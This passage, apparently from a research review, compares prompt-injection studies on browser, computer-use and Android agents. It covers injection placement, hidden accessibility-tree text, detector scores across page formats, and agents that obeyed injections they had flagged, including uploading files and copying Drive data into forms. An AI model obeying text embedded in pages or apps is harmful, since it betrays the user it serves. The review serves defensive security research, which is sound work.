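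The two versions differed in much more than their inputs. Anthropic's computer-use software had an extra layer of protection against injections, which the browser-use framework lacked. The attacks were meant to make computer-use agents do things like upload a local file or run a script, and to make browser-use agents find information in the user's Google Drive and enter it in a form. The browser-use agents could also see the page as well as its elements, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of screenshots from that of text.

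Cao and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to Anthropic's defences. The extra layer could plausibly explain the pop-up results, but to explain the gap it would also have to be much less effective against chat messages.

A smaller test shows that relying on screenshots doesn't by itself protect an agent. UI-TARS, which works from screenshots, attempted the attacker's goal in 78.95% of cases on Amazon (which matches 15 of the 19 browser-use cases) and 70% on Messenger (7 of 10). It never achieved the goal, but Cao and colleagues observed that it also struggled with basic tasks.

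### Placement and delivery on Android

*Not an A11y* distinguishes an injection's location in an app from the input that carries it to the agent. In tests on Android phones, the researchers placed injections in nine locations, eight of which the agent read through the phone's accessibility data. In those eight cases, the attacker wanted the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, which is harmless information that shows whether the agent followed the injection.

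The tests covered two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, each with two open models. The table shows attack success rates. Each MobileRun figure comes from 20 runs and each Mobile-Use figure from only five.

| Location of the injection | MobileRun, Gemma 4 | MobileRun, Qwen 3.6 | Mobile-Use, Gemma 4 | Mobile-Use, Qwen 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 80% | 25% | 80% | 0% |
| Overlay in the app in use | 75% | 20% | 60% | 0% |
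| Overlay from another app | 50% | 5% | 60% | 0% |
| Text only in the accessibility tree | 95% | 65% | 80% | 40% |
| Web page | 95% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Calendar event | 70% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Note | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Contact details | 85% | 65% | 60% | 0% |

With Qwen 3.6 on MobileRun, the success rates of eight injections ranged from 5% to 90%, although all arrived through the same kind of input. The most successful was in a grocery list that the user had asked the agent to summarise, and it presented the build number as another item on the list. The least successful was an overlay from an unrelated app. As in TRAP, the injection's connection to the user's task seems to matter more than the input that delivers it.

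The ninth location was a guide that MobileRun keeps to help its planning model operate a particular app. The guide never appears on the screen or in the accessibility tree. When the researchers added an instruction to it, the attack succeeded in all 20 runs across the two models. An outsider would normally find it much harder to change this guide than to send an email or write a web page, but the result shows that material outside the page can mislead an agent.

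MobileRun can also work with or without screenshots. In its simpler mode, in which one model chooses each action, adding screenshots raised the average success rate from 85% to 90% with Gemma 4 but lowered it from 55% to 43% with Qwen 3.6. In the mode with a separate planning model, adding them lowered the rate from 89% to 62% with Gemma 4 and from 58% to 51% with Qwen 3.6.

Most of Gemma 4's drop from 89% to 62% came from notifications and overlays. The overlay in the app the agent was using succeeded in all five runs without screenshots and in none with them. The screenshots may have made it clearer that the text came from something on top of the app. But each combination had only five runs, and the researchers warn that searches and open pages left over from earlier runs may have affected the results.

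### The same page in four forms

In BrowseSafe++, Chen and colleagues compared inputs more directly, though for detecting injections rather than operating a website. They gave detectors each page as HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree or a screenshot, with the same injection in every format. They also included clean copies of the pages, so a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising suspicious subjects or layouts. The table shows F1 scores, where 100 is perfect.

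| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 91.30 | 91.55 | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79.06 | 70.38 | 76.25 | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 79.97 | 79.51 | 83.23 | 78.70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 | 71.80 | 72.61 | 64.81 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 77.98 | 71.81 | 78.43 | 37.53 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 | 93.26 | 92.98 | 93.32 |

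The form of the page made almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra, the strongest general-purpose model in the test, but it mattered a good deal to some weaker ones. GPT-5.4 nano had low accuracy on screenshots but few false alarms, which together imply that it found only about a quarter of the injections. This fits Liao and colleagues' explanation that models recognise injections better in text, at least for small models. Some of these models may instead have had trouble reading small print in a screenshot of a whole page.

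Chen and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, which consists of two small detectors, one for text and one for screenshots, on pages from the same benchmark. Its score of 93.32 on screenshots shows that they contained enough information to find most of the injections, so the weaker models' poor results reflect their own limits.

Different forms of the page also revealed different injections. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model, found 73.70% of injections in its best text format, but 87.68% when a warning in any of the three text formats counted as a detection. Some of this gain could come just from asking the model three times. False alarms from all three formats would also count, and the model already flagged between 15% and 35% of clean pages, depending on the format.

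The format also affected detection of some kinds of injection more than others. In Markdown, models' detection rate was 14 to 16 percentage points lower for injections that tried to change the agent's role or preferences, or offered it a new tool, but only about 4 points lower for direct commands to ignore earlier instructions.

Giving an agent a page in a form that makes an injection easier to detect doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page in a separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, compared with 1.97% for GPT-5.5. Many of these failures apparently happened even though the agent received the page in a form it could understand.

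### Whether disagreement between inputs is the main weakness

Alternatively, agents may be most vulnerable when their inputs conflict, for example when a button's visible label doesn't match its accessibility label. An agent that receives both must choose between them, and an attacker can exploit whichever it relies on more.

Injections often work even when they appear in every input, so disagreement between the inputs isn't the main weakness, and an attack doesn't need it to succeed. The forum comments in RedTeamCUA, the pop-ups in VPI-Bench and the original injections in BrowseSafe++ were all visible on the page and present in its text, and all three kinds misled capable models.

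The Android study allows a rough check of whether an attack is more effective when the agent has no screenshot to compare with the accessibility tree. One injection was only in the tree, so an agent that also had a screenshot received two conflicting accounts of the screen. The attack succeeded in 16 of 20 MobileRun runs across both models with screenshots on, and in 16 of 20 with them off. The agents evidently didn't use the screenshot to check whether the text was on display.

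A person could read the four injections in web pages, calendar events, notes and contacts. Together, they succeeded in 60 of 80 runs with screenshots and 63 of 80 without. The injection that caused disagreement was therefore about as effective as the ones that didn't. This is weak evidence, because the injections also differed in their tasks and wording. A better test, which none of the five studies runs, would give the same words to an agent that receives both inputs, placing them only on the screen, only in the tree, and in both.

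Other experiments show that changing one input can be enough to mislead an agent. AdvAgent altered an agent's actions with text that never appeared in the screenshot, and in the 2024 pop-up study a misleading accessibility label made agents click more often. These results show that agents act on text the user can't see, but not that a conflict between inputs misleads them. AdaptiveVPI's notices created no such conflict, because the agents received neither the address behind the button nor anything else that contradicted its label.

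Disagreement between the accessibility tree and the screenshot more clearly helps an attacker avoid detection. A person watching the screen or a detector that reads only screenshots can miss text that exists only in the tree. The Android researchers suggest comparing the two and flagging anything that appears only in the tree, though they haven't tested this. Such a check could catch hidden instructions but not a malicious comment or email, which looks the same in both. It would also have to allow for legitimate differences, since an accessibility label can add details that aren't on the screen.
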